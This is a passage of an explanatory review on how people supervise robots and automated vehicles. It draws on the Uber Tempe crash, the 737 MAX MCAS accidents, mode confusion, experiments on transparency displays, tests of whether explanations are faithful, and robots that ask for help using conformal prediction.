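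Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet. The company could watch recordings of its operators but did so infrequently, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. From its checks between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones.

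The operator broke a clear rule, and the NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But it also calls long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the under-monitoring described earlier. It lists Uber's poor oversight and weak safety culture as contributing causes, and also mentions the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Occasional checks found eighteen violations, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one unusually careless person.

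The crash is better evidence for Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks than for lost driving skill, since the operator looked up too late to use any skill. Uber gave the operator almost nothing to do for most of the trip, but relied on her for the emergencies that its system was not allowed to handle. After the crash, the company put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay.

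### Drivers in partly automated cars

Ordinary drivers now supervise automation too, in cars that steer and control their own speed but need someone to watch the road. They are not all as distracted as the operator in Tempe. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

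Part of the disagreement may come from what the car leaves the driver to do. A 2014 review of driving research compared adaptive cruise control with highly automated driving. Adaptive cruise control regulates only speed and distance, so the driver still has to attend to the road, while a highly automated car allows her to do something else. With either system, drivers who did other things were less aware of the situation than people driving manually.

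## How does opacity lead people to step in wrongly, or not at all?

Even an operator who never looks away from the screen can make the wrong decision if she can't tell what the robot is doing. Suppose our delivery robot stops halfway across an apparently empty side street. If its wheels have locked, she should send someone to fetch it before a car comes. If it has detected a car that her screen doesn't show, driving it forward could cause a collision.

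An operator can miss a needed intervention, which leaves a faulty robot running, or intervene needlessly and interrupt a healthy one. Operators can easily avoid either mistake by constantly making the other. For example, an operator who stops the robot at every kerb will miss very few faults but will often interrupt it needlessly. Crash statistics mostly reveal missed interventions, so they are of little use for judging how well people supervise.

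### How likely must a fault be?

How sure she should be before stopping the robot depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a fault, given everything she can see, and let C be the cost of a mistake. If she waits, her expected cost is p × C(missed). If she stops the robot, it is (1 − p) × C(needless). Stopping is therefore better when p × C(missed) is larger than (1 − p) × C(needless), which we can rearrange as

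p > C(needless) / (C(needless) + C(missed))

If missing a fault is ten times as bad as stopping needlessly, the operator should stop the robot whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. She should therefore stop it even when she is 90% sure that nothing is wrong.

Odd behaviour is evidence of a fault, but only weak evidence if healthy robots often behave oddly too. Suppose faults occur on 1% of trips, and the robot behaves oddly on 80% of faulty trips and 10% of healthy ones. Now suppose explanations account for most of the odd behaviour on healthy trips, so that only 1% of healthy trips still puzzle the operator. (These numbers are all invented.) The table shows what happens over 10,000 trips.

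| | Faulty trips | Healthy trips | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Odd behaviour, no explanations | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Odd behaviour that remains unexplained | 80 | 99 | 45% |

Without explanations, the probability of a fault given odd behaviour is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%. This is below the threshold, so a rational operator waits. She will miss all 100 faults, and recordings of 80 of them will show her watching the robot behave strangely and doing nothing. Stopping the robot each time would have been worse, even though waiting looks like complacency. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 10, waiting does 1,000 units in total. Stopping at every oddity does 990 units through needless stops and 200 through the 20 faults that gave no sign, for a total of 1,190.

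With explanations, she should stop the robot whenever its behaviour remains unexplained. The total loss from her mistakes is then 99 + 200 = 299, although the robot breaks down as often as before.

The explanations help only because they account for odd behavior on healthy trips but not on faulty ones. Suppose instead that the robot gave a plausible reason for nine out of ten oddities, whatever their cause. Eight faulty trips and 99 healthy ones would remain unexplained, so the probability of a fault on an unexplained trip would again be about 7.5%. After hundreds of explanations, the operator would be no better at telling a faulty robot from a healthy one.

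How bad each mistake would be matters just as much. If a missed fault were 13 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would fall to 7.1%, and she should stop even the opaque robot whenever it behaved oddly. If a missed fault could kill a cyclist, the ratio might be 1,000 to 1, and the threshold would be 0.1%. But about 0.2% of the trips that look normal are faulty (20 out of 8,930), so she would have to stop the robot even when it seemed fine, which means it should not be on the road.

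Real operators don't do these sums, and they often have options between waiting and stopping. For example, an operator can slow the robot down while she checks another camera. This does little harm if nothing is wrong, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of a fault than stopping does.

### Blame changes the costs

The operator may also consider the consequences for herself, including blame, rather than the consequences for everyone. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, report an experiment that grew out of observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but not the robot. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

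People who don't know why a robot did something may therefore blame a colleague for it. But an operator who expects people to blame the robot has less to lose by waiting. If her loss from a missed fault is 4 instead of 10, her threshold for stepping in rises from 9.1% to 20%. This is a conjecture, since Kim and Hinds studied blame rather than interventions.

She might also be wrong to expect this. In a 2019 study described by NC State, participants usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. But in the experiments reported in *Hazardous machinery: the assignment of agency and blame to robots*, the people responsible for safe operation got about as much blame whether the harm involved a robot or an ordinary machine, even though the robot attracted extra blame.

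### Novices step in early

Whether a robot seems to be acting oddly depends on who is watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. Each person watched four recorded runs, in which the robot got stuck or chose a poor route at a point the researchers had planned. Participants could intervene once per run by marking a place on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

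Novices intervened earlier than the other groups, usually because the robot had stopped, come close to an obstacle or returned to an area it had already covered. The others gave it more time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. Experience seems to partly substitute for an explanation here, since someone who knows that a working robot often pauses at a wall finds a pause less suspicious.

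An operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether she should step in. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, but after help from novices the area it covered was not significantly different. Some novices sent it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2).

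In one scenario, even the experts would have done better to leave the robot alone. It drove normally until late in the run, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake, so most of the others had presumably intervened needlessly over something else.

These differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest. The analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as if a different person had supervised each one, and five experts are too few to represent experts in general. People could also intervene only once per run, so they couldn't try something small and correct it later.

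Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice when it needed help. That would work for a robot stuck against a wall, because its software can detect the problem. It would not have helped with the long tunnel, because the robot's software had selected that route as the right one.

### A detour without a reason

A robot with more freedom will more often do something its operator did not plan. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied how this affects trust by sending 82 people, mostly students, on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The participants had to reach a supply drop in time. In training, the robot led them there over a bridge, but in the mission itself it turned off the planned route towards the river. It said nothing to half of them and told the rest that the river had dried up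 and that it had found a faster route.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The ratings fell after the silent detour but remained stable after the explained one, which left a gap of 1.2 points between the groups. The robot's regular status updates had made no difference in training, when everything went to plan, so people apparently needed information mainly when the robot surprised them. The updates did not noticeably increase their workload.

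The silent detour could easily lead an operator to intervene needlessly. Kox and her co-authors describe a baffled operator who takes manual control of a drone after it correctly changes course to avoid a collision. However, participants in their experiment had to stay close to the robot wherever it went and couldn't intervene, so the experiment shows only a loss of trust that might lead to takeovers.

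It also shows why explanations can be risky. In half the missions the riverbed was dry and the team arrived two minutes early. In the other half there was quicksand, and the mission failed. The robot gave the same explanation in both cases, and people trusted it about equally until the outcome appeared on the screen. The explanation therefore protected trust equally well whether the decision was good or bad. To help someone decide whether to intervene, the robot would have had to say how it knew the river was dry, or how sure it was.

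Once people learned the outcome, it mattered more than the explanation. At the end, success and failure differed by 1.6 points, while the explanation still made a difference of 0.8 points. An operator who has to decide at the turning doesn't yet know the outcome.

### Working with a faultless partner

Opacity can lead people to make mistakes even when the machine makes none. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired each of 24 students with a software agent in a computer game. The two players had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent carried out its tasks perfectly but reported only when it had finished one.

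Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, they had to give the agent a command for each step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these steps. At the third, they could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a particular colour, and it decided where to look. At the highest, it also decided which block to fetch next and could complete the whole task alone.

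As autonomy increased, students found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to follow and predict. At the highest level, the student and agent wasted more time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often. Students lost ten blocks by dropping them in the wrong place or delivering them out of order, while the agent lost none. Five of these losses came at the highest level and three at the lowest.

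The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels of autonomy, yet the team did not finish significantly faster. Johnson and colleagues conclude that growing opacity offset the benefits of autonomy. They also report that 83% of students did not get their best time at the highest level, but this adds almost no support because we would expect 75% if all four levels were equally good.

The errors are stronger evidence than the times, but their cause is uncertain. The agent became more opaque as it became more autonomous, and the researchers did not test a fully autonomous agent that kept its partner informed. Such a test could show whether the students coordinated badly because they lacked information or because they no longer had a part in the plan. The students ranked the third level as their favorite, and one reason they gave was that it was automatic but still left them in control.

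### Mode confusion

The students in the block game at least knew how much the agent was doing. Many machines switch between modes, settings that change how they respond to the same situation or command. Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. It is a common cause of what the aviation researchers David Woods and Nadine Sarter call automation surprises, when a machine does something its user did not expect and cannot explain.

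Suppose our operator pushes the joystick forward. In manual mode this drives the robot forward, but in automatic mode it tells the robot to go faster along its own route. If she wrongly thinks she is in manual mode, she will expect the robot to go straight, and it may turn left into the road. Her first reaction may be to push harder, which speeds it up.

An operator can also misread the robot's behaviour. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, imagines a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. This is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it should be flying back to base. The operator can see the hovering, but she can't judge it unless she knows which phase of the task the robot is in.

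The best-known example from aviation is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot appears to have been in a different mode, in which the same entry meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. The display showed "-3.3" in one mode and "-33" in the other. The investigators could not prove this explanation, but it fits the flight path.

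Mode confusion is harder to correct than ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing why the robot has stopped, because an operator who is mistakenly sure she knows the mode has no reason to look for more information.

### A function the pilots did not know about

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced a worse problem in 2018, because Boeing had not told them about one of the aircraft's automatic functions or described it in their manual. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the function, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

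On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain raised it again more than twenty times with the switches on his control column. The switches stopped MCAS, but it started again five seconds after he released them. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

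The captain kept intervening, and each correction was right but not enough to end the struggle. He could have ended it with two other switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. But the standard procedure described a stabiliser that keeps moving, and this one moved and stopped. Another automatic function, the speed trim system, also moves a 737's stabiliser for short periods in normal flight, so the movement was not clearly a sign of a fault. The crew also had to deal with other warnings at the same time, including a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings.

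Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and deal with it within seconds. In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Unlike the test pilots, the Lion Air crew seemed to have several problems to diagnose at once.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they turned off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely without knowing about MCAS. But afterwards they reported that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, because that was the function they knew, so the next crew was not warned about the real danger.

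After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure for turning off the motor and then told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of failure and did turn off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including controlling their speed.

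Both positions are compatible with the view that pilots got too little information, and got it too late. Pilots can learn from a bulletin that a function exists, but reading it doesn't give them practice at recognising that function among other alarms. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could act, and US regulators required simulator training. The redesign probably matters more than the training, because it makes the dangerous situation much less likely.

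### When withholding information helps

However, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey used a mathematical model in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) to show that a team can sometimes do better if the robot hides what it can do.

In their main example, a person and a robot arm build a tower of blocks together. A capable robot can reach every block, while a confused one can reach only the small blocks nearby. The person doesn't know which kind she has, but she updates her beliefs after each of its actions:

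new belief ∝ old belief × probability that this kind of robot would act this way

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If only a capable robot would pick up a large block, a person who sees the robot do so learns that it is capable. If capable and incapable robots both always pick up small blocks, she learns nothing from watching, and the robot is opaque in the model's sense. The model then finds the actions that give the team the highest expected total reward, taking into account how each action affects the person's beliefs.

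Opacity can be better for the team because revealing an ability means giving up some reward. Suppose, using our own numbers rather than the model's, that a demonstration loses the team 3 points and that each turn after the person understands it earns 1 extra point. If she understands at once, the demonstration raises the total score only when more than three turns remain. If she needs four turns to understand, more than seven must remain. Sagheb and colleagues likewise find that opacity is more likely to be best when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly. They tested their theory with 43 people, online and in person. In short interactions, people earned more with opaque robots and rated them about as highly as transparent ones.

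The result depends on assumptions that often fail when somebody supervises a robot. In the model, the person and the robot have exactly the same goal, which is known to both. The robot also has accurate information about its own capability, which doesn't change during the task. The person is a teammate who chooses her own moves but doesn't separately decide whether to stop the robot because it has broken down. The Uber car in Tempe fits none of these assumptions well. Its software did not recognise that the pedestrian was crossing, so it had no accurate assessment of the danger to reveal or withhold.

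The model is more relevant to small, routine movements. If our delivery robot exaggerated every turn to show where it was going, it would take longer and might annoy people who could already guess. It can reasonably exaggerate only the turns they would not expect.

The model also includes two kinds of opaque robot. One stays opaque whatever the person does, and the other stays opaque only while she makes the best moves for the team. An odd move by the person can force the second kind to show what it can do. An operator might make such a move deliberately, for example by asking a robot to back up a little in a safe place before relying on it to reverse out of a road.

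## Does displaying a robot's reasons and plans improve interventions?

In many experiments, people judged more accurately when to follow a machine's advice if a screen showed how the machine arrived at it. But they often improved by accepting more good advice rather than by catching more bad advice. When a robot is about to make a mistake, the operator mainly needs to catch the bad advice. A recent study of Army pilots recommends hiding the reasons most of the time, though its figures only partly support this.

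### Three levels of information on one screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a screen can show about a robot into three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first covers the robot's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. The second covers its reasons, including the constraints on it. The third covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain those predictions are.

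One of their examples is a small ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. The table describes the screen that *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used for a simulated version of this vehicle.

| Level | What the soldier can learn | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Where the vehicle is going and what state it is in | A vehicle icon on a mapped route, with its sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red |
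| 2. Reasons | What could help or hinder it on the way | Red zones for possible shelling, jamming or difficult ground, and green zones for fire support, clear signals or smooth ground |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What state it will be in at the end | A second set of icons for its expected condition, and zones that look more or less solid depending on how certain they are |

Suppose the vehicle turns off the direct path. A soldier with only the first level sees the turn and a healthy battery. The second level adds a red jamming zone on the direct path, which probably explains the turn. The third level shows that the detour will leave the battery in the yellow, so she may overrule the vehicle if the squad needs it again that afternoon.

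These levels do not build on each other as Endsley's do. Chen and colleagues point out that somebody in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. They also don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because a screen that shows a robot is unreliable should make people trust the robot less.

### Counting good and bad acceptances

An operator can avoid rejecting good advice by accepting everything, so to judge whether a display helps, we need both the share of correct advice she accepts (H) and the share of wrong advice she accepts (F). Researchers combine them into a measure called sensitivity:

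d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. If the operator accepts correct and wrong advice at the same rate, d′ is 0, whatever that rate is.

Suppose that without a display she accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, and that with one she accepts 95% and 50%. Her d′ rises from about 1.53 (1.28 − (−0.25)) to 1.64 (1.64 − 0). The table shows the results for 400 recommendations, 300 of them correct.

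| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 270 | 285 |
| Correct advice rejected | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 50 |
| Right decisions in total | 330 | 335 |

The display improves both her sensitivity and her total score. With it, she rejects correct advice 15 fewer times but accepts wrong advice ten more times, so it does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. When the advice is "cross now" and a cyclist is coming, accepting it is far more than 1.5 times as bad.

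With the same display and a d′ of 1.64, she could keep accepting 90% of the correct advice while accepting only about 36% of the wrong advice. She accepts more wrong advice because the display has also made her readier to agree, a tendency researchers call bias and measure separately from d′.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure what the operator does after she rejects the advice. Chen and colleagues list an outcome in which the operator overrides a machine that is wrong, but her correction is also wrong. The novices who sent a robot into a narrow tunnel show how easily this could happen.

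### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured both kinds of acceptance in a computer task with 131 students. On each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two simulated uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. These factors were weighted differently in each mission, and conditions such as rain could change them. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

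For half of the missions, the screen showed little more than how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and how it had adjusted the figures for the conditions. If the Recommender had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and a participant could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. Finding a mistake was not enough reason to reject the advice, because some correct recommendations also contained small errors that did not affect the choice.

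With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, and their sensitivity rose. They also decided faster, felt less burdened and trusted the Recommender more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing.

The researchers report these effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation an effect explains once the other effects are set aside. By convention, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large. The effect was .34 for accepting correct advice, .16 for sensitivity and .18 for bias, but only .05 for trust.

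Some participants also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. The Recommender was right 90% of the time when the label was "highly" confident and 60% of the time when it was "somewhat" confident. The labels brought no overall benefit. Participants rejected more of the less confident advice, but they rejected correct as well as wrong advice.

Part of the reason is that even the less confident advice was right 60% of the time, so anyone who rejected all of it would have been right only 40% of the time. The labels should have shown participants when to study the graph more closely, but the fuller display did not help them use the labels any better. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast these results with a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct.

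A related 2023 experiment suggests why the extra information did not help people catch mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the advice would be before each block of missions. A fuller display helped people reject more of the wrong recommendations only when they expected unreliable advice. People seem to check a display for mistakes mainly when they expect some. This is a problem for supervising robots, because an operator who has watched a delivery robot cross safely 500 times has little reason to study its screen on the next crossing.

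In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency led people managing several uncrewed vehicles to accept more wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity.

### Watching a ground robot

Boyce and colleagues tested the squad vehicle's screen on 45 students in three groups of 15. The first group saw only the vehicle's current status, the second also saw the coloured zones, and the third saw the projections and uncertainty as well. Participants could not direct or stop the simulated vehicle. They watched it follow its route and answered questions such as which of its resources were in good condition.

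The three groups averaged .78, .78 and .76 on the questions they could all answer from their screens. The groups differed on an overall statistical test, but follow-up tests showed no difference on any single question. The second group did far better than the first at explaining why the vehicle's resources had fallen (.86 against .31), but the first group's screen did not show the zones that explained the drop. This is evidence that people can read the zones, but little evidence that the zones improve awareness in general.

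Boyce and colleagues had predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although two of them, Boyce and Chen, had co-written the report a year earlier that warned against expecting this. On one questionnaire, trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without projections, from 57.2 to 60.7, and no two groups differed significantly. On another, changes in trust did not differ reliably between groups.

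The third level was the least successful. When asked what they had found useful on the screen, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the icons for the vehicle's current condition, and none named the icons for its expected condition. Most people in the second group named the coloured zones. Adding projections may have drawn attention away from the reasons, or the two sets of icons may have looked too much alike. The added information did not measurably raise workload, but the groups were small and the participants had nothing else to do.

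### Reviews and studies of experts

A 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens cover much more of this research. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, both indicate that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or a higher workload. Their summary does not cover how often this happens or whether people catch more mistakes when it does.

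Tatasciore and colleagues list several studies that tested experts on more realistic tasks and also generally found better performance with transparency, including a 2024 study of ship navigation by van de Merwe and others. But they cite the navigation study as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent. A navigator with ten minutes before two ships come close can study a collision-avoidance system's reasons, but she may not have time if another ship turns unexpectedly.

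Experts in these settings often supervise a machine and step in if necessary, but the students in the vehicle-choice task judged one finished recommendation at a time. That is more like approving a robot's proposed crossing than stopping a robot that is already moving, so good results with advice are only indirect evidence about interventions.

### The Army aviators

The main evidence against constant transparency comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. They tested 24 military aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop simulator. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, retune a radio, keep a moving target centred and manage fuel at the same time.

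A program estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks. It could automate a task when the estimate rose too high and return one to the aviator when the estimate fell too low. The automation scored about 80% to 85% on each task.

Every aviator worked in four conditions, one for each combination of display and handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a change, and some settings the aviator could adjust. The opaque display had only the switches for each task. In voluntary handoffs, a coloured switch suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the program made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

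Vogl and colleagues found that the transparent display raised workload (an effect of .35) and that the opaque one gave better situation awareness (.29). Voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness more (.58) and also raised trust (.34). Transparency had no significant effect on trust (.11, p = .098). The researchers recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, with the reasons shown only in training, in quiet phases of a flight or when the aviator asks.

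However, the averages in the report do not fit its conclusion about displays very well. The table below combines the two kinds of handoff. Vogl and colleagues gave some scores a minus sign so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. The table restores the original signs, so higher scores mean better performance in every row except the first.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display | Better result |
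|---|---|---|---|
| Workload the aviators reported (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No reliable difference |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Transparent |
| Score for responding to the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Transparent |
| Understanding the current situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Opaque |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Transparent |

The aviators did not report a higher workload with the transparent display. The displays differed reliably on only two workload measures, multitasking and the warning lights. The averages for both were better with the transparent display, but the text of the report describes the opposite. Either the averages or the description must be wrong, and if the averages are right, there is little evidence that transparency raised workload.

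The opaque display had a real but modest advantage in understanding, which may not extend to other situations. The researchers measured understanding by freezing the simulation and asking questions such as which tasks had recently been automated, and foresight with questions such as how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. Neither of these questions has much to do with judging whether the automation is making a mistake.

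This also affects the handoff result. Aviators scored about 0.84 on understanding with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. Someone who has just pressed a switch will more easily remember which task she automated. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that she understands the automation better in other ways.

When handoffs were forced, the aviators spent about 26% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 13% when handoffs were voluntary. Their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ reliably between the two conditions, and viewing time was the only single measure of trust that did.

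Vogl and colleagues interpret the aviators' reduced monitoring as better calibrated trust, but it could equally be complacency, especially since the automation made mistakes. To distinguish the two, they would have to show that aviators monitored the automation less when it was doing well and more when it was doing badly.

There is still a better case for voluntary handoffs than for opaque displays. The aviators also did much better at the radio task when they controlled the handoffs, averaging 69 compared with 44 when the handoffs were forced. But the forced condition took away all their control over the automation, so we do not know whether they would have minded a forced handoff that they could immediately reverse.

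The researchers acknowledge several limits, including the small sample, the simple simulator and the short time the aviators had to build trust. They compared a panel that was always visible with no panel, and did not test showing the reasons on request. That may well be a good compromise, but an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong may never ask.

### What may divide the results

Time pressure and competing tasks are the obvious explanations for the disagreement. The students choosing a vehicle had 25 seconds and no other task, while the aviators had four tasks at once and five seconds to respond to a light. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 37.5 metres in 25 seconds, so its operator often has to decide faster than the students did.

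But these two factors probably do not explain everything. Tatasciore and her co-authors had already studied transparency with a competing task in 2023 and under time pressure in 2024. In both experiments, people used the automation more accurately with a fuller display, without taking longer to decide or reporting a higher workload.

The screens' content may matter more. The Recommender's graph contained evidence about whether each piece of advice was right, such as a missing rain symbol. The aviators' panel gave the program's reasons for automating a task but little help in judging how well the automation was performing. The panel also had settings to adjust, so part of any extra effort may have come from the controls rather than the information. An operator might similarly learn from her screen that a robot chose a road because it was short, without learning whether the robot has seen the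 cyclist.

The experiments also differ in whether the machine ever failed. If all the advice is correct, participants who accept more of it always do better, so a display that merely makes the machine look convincing will seem to succeed. Researchers also cannot calculate d′, because there is no wrong advice from which to calculate F. The squad-vehicle experiment gave participants no advice to accept or reject, so it cannot show whether the screen would help them catch a failure.

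Some of the disagreement also comes from researchers interpreting earlier work differently. Vogl and colleagues cite van de Merwe's review and Gegoff's experiment when they warn that the added load of a transparent display may outweigh its benefits. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the same review for the finding that transparency need not increase workload, and they report that Gegoff's participants decided faster and found the task less demanding with the fuller display.

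For a delivery robot, this suggests showing less information, chosen for the decision the operator has to make. A screen that outlines each object the robot has detected lets the operator check whether it has missed a cyclist. An explanation of how the software weighed distance against battery life would be more useful to the person planning the next day's routes.

### Is the displayed reason the real one?

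In these experiments, the researchers built the machine themselves, so they could make the display match what determined its behaviour. When the Recommender did not account for rain, its graph left rain out. A learned policy has no such list of factors to display, and a description generated by a second program is faithful only if it identifies what actually determined the robot's behaviour.

An unfaithful explanation can hide the clue an operator needs. Suppose the Recommender still overlooked the rain, but a separate program wrote a sensible justification for every plan and mentioned the rain because a good planner would consider it. Participants reading the justification would see no sign of the omission. In the earlier example, the display raised the share of wrong advice the operator accepted from 40% to 50%. If a persuasive text raised it to 55% instead, her d′ would be about 1.52,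 slightly lower than with no display.

Engineers can test a robot's explanation by removing the stated cause from a recording and checking whether the robot still responds the same way. Suppose a delivery robot swerves and its screen shows "avoiding a puddle". If the robot still swerves after they remove the puddle, the puddle may not have been the reason. If it drives straight after they remove a lamp post's shadow, the shadow was probably the reason.

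This test can also mislead. If either the puddle or the shadow alone would have made the robot swerve, removing just one changes nothing, even though the explanation is partly true. Editing the picture can also create odd patches unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network may react to those. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test on many recordings and compare the results with those of removing objects that the explanation did not mention.

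If removing the cause given in an explanation changes the robot's movement in 90 of 100 recordings, while removing something else of similar size changes it in 5, the explanations contain a lot of information about what drives the robot. If the figures are 30 and 25, the explanations contain very little, however sensible they sound. The operator cannot run such tests in the two seconds before a collision, so the maker has to run them beforehand and again after retraining the policy.

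Some robots write out a subtask, such as "grasp the handles", before they move. These subtasks are better evidence of why a robot moved than a description added afterwards, because the movement partly depends on them. But the part of the network that produces the movement also receives the camera images, and it may respond to something in them that isn't in the subtask. Engineers can check this by keeping the image the same and changing the subtask. If the arm reaches for the handles even when the subtask is "wait", a supervisor who reads the subtask learns little about what the arm will do.

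Plans are easier to verify than reasons. If the screen shows a left turn and the robot turns right, anyone can see that the display was wrong, and software can count such errors over thousands of trips without an operator's help. The software can also draw the robot's next movement from the same numbers it sends to the motors, so the line on the screen matches the command even when nobody can explain the command. With many learned policies, that line would cover only a short stretch ahead, and the operator would still have to judge whether the movement was safe.

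## What makes control usable when a robot's workings cannot be inspected?

An operator's job is easier if the robot requests her input when its confidence is low, if an alarm goes off before the robot fails, and if she can stop it without causing an accident. Engineers can add all three features to a robot that runs on a learned policy without having to explain how the policy works.

### Robots that ask for help

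A robot that never asks for help will sometimes confidently do the wrong thing, but asking about every step would save its operator little work. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold from past cases, to decide when a robot should ask. They believe they were the first to apply it to robots that plan in language. In their system, KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five options.

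Suppose the maker of our delivery robot has collected 99 past situations at the kerb, and a person has recorded the right action for each. The maker scores each case by subtracting the model's confidence in the right action from 1, so a high score means that the model did badly. It then sorts the scores from small to large and picks the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

where N is the number of past cases and ε is the error rate the maker will accept. With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. It acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks.

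| Situation | Model's confidence | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Cross 0.85, wait 0.10, other crossing 0.05 | Cross | Crosses |
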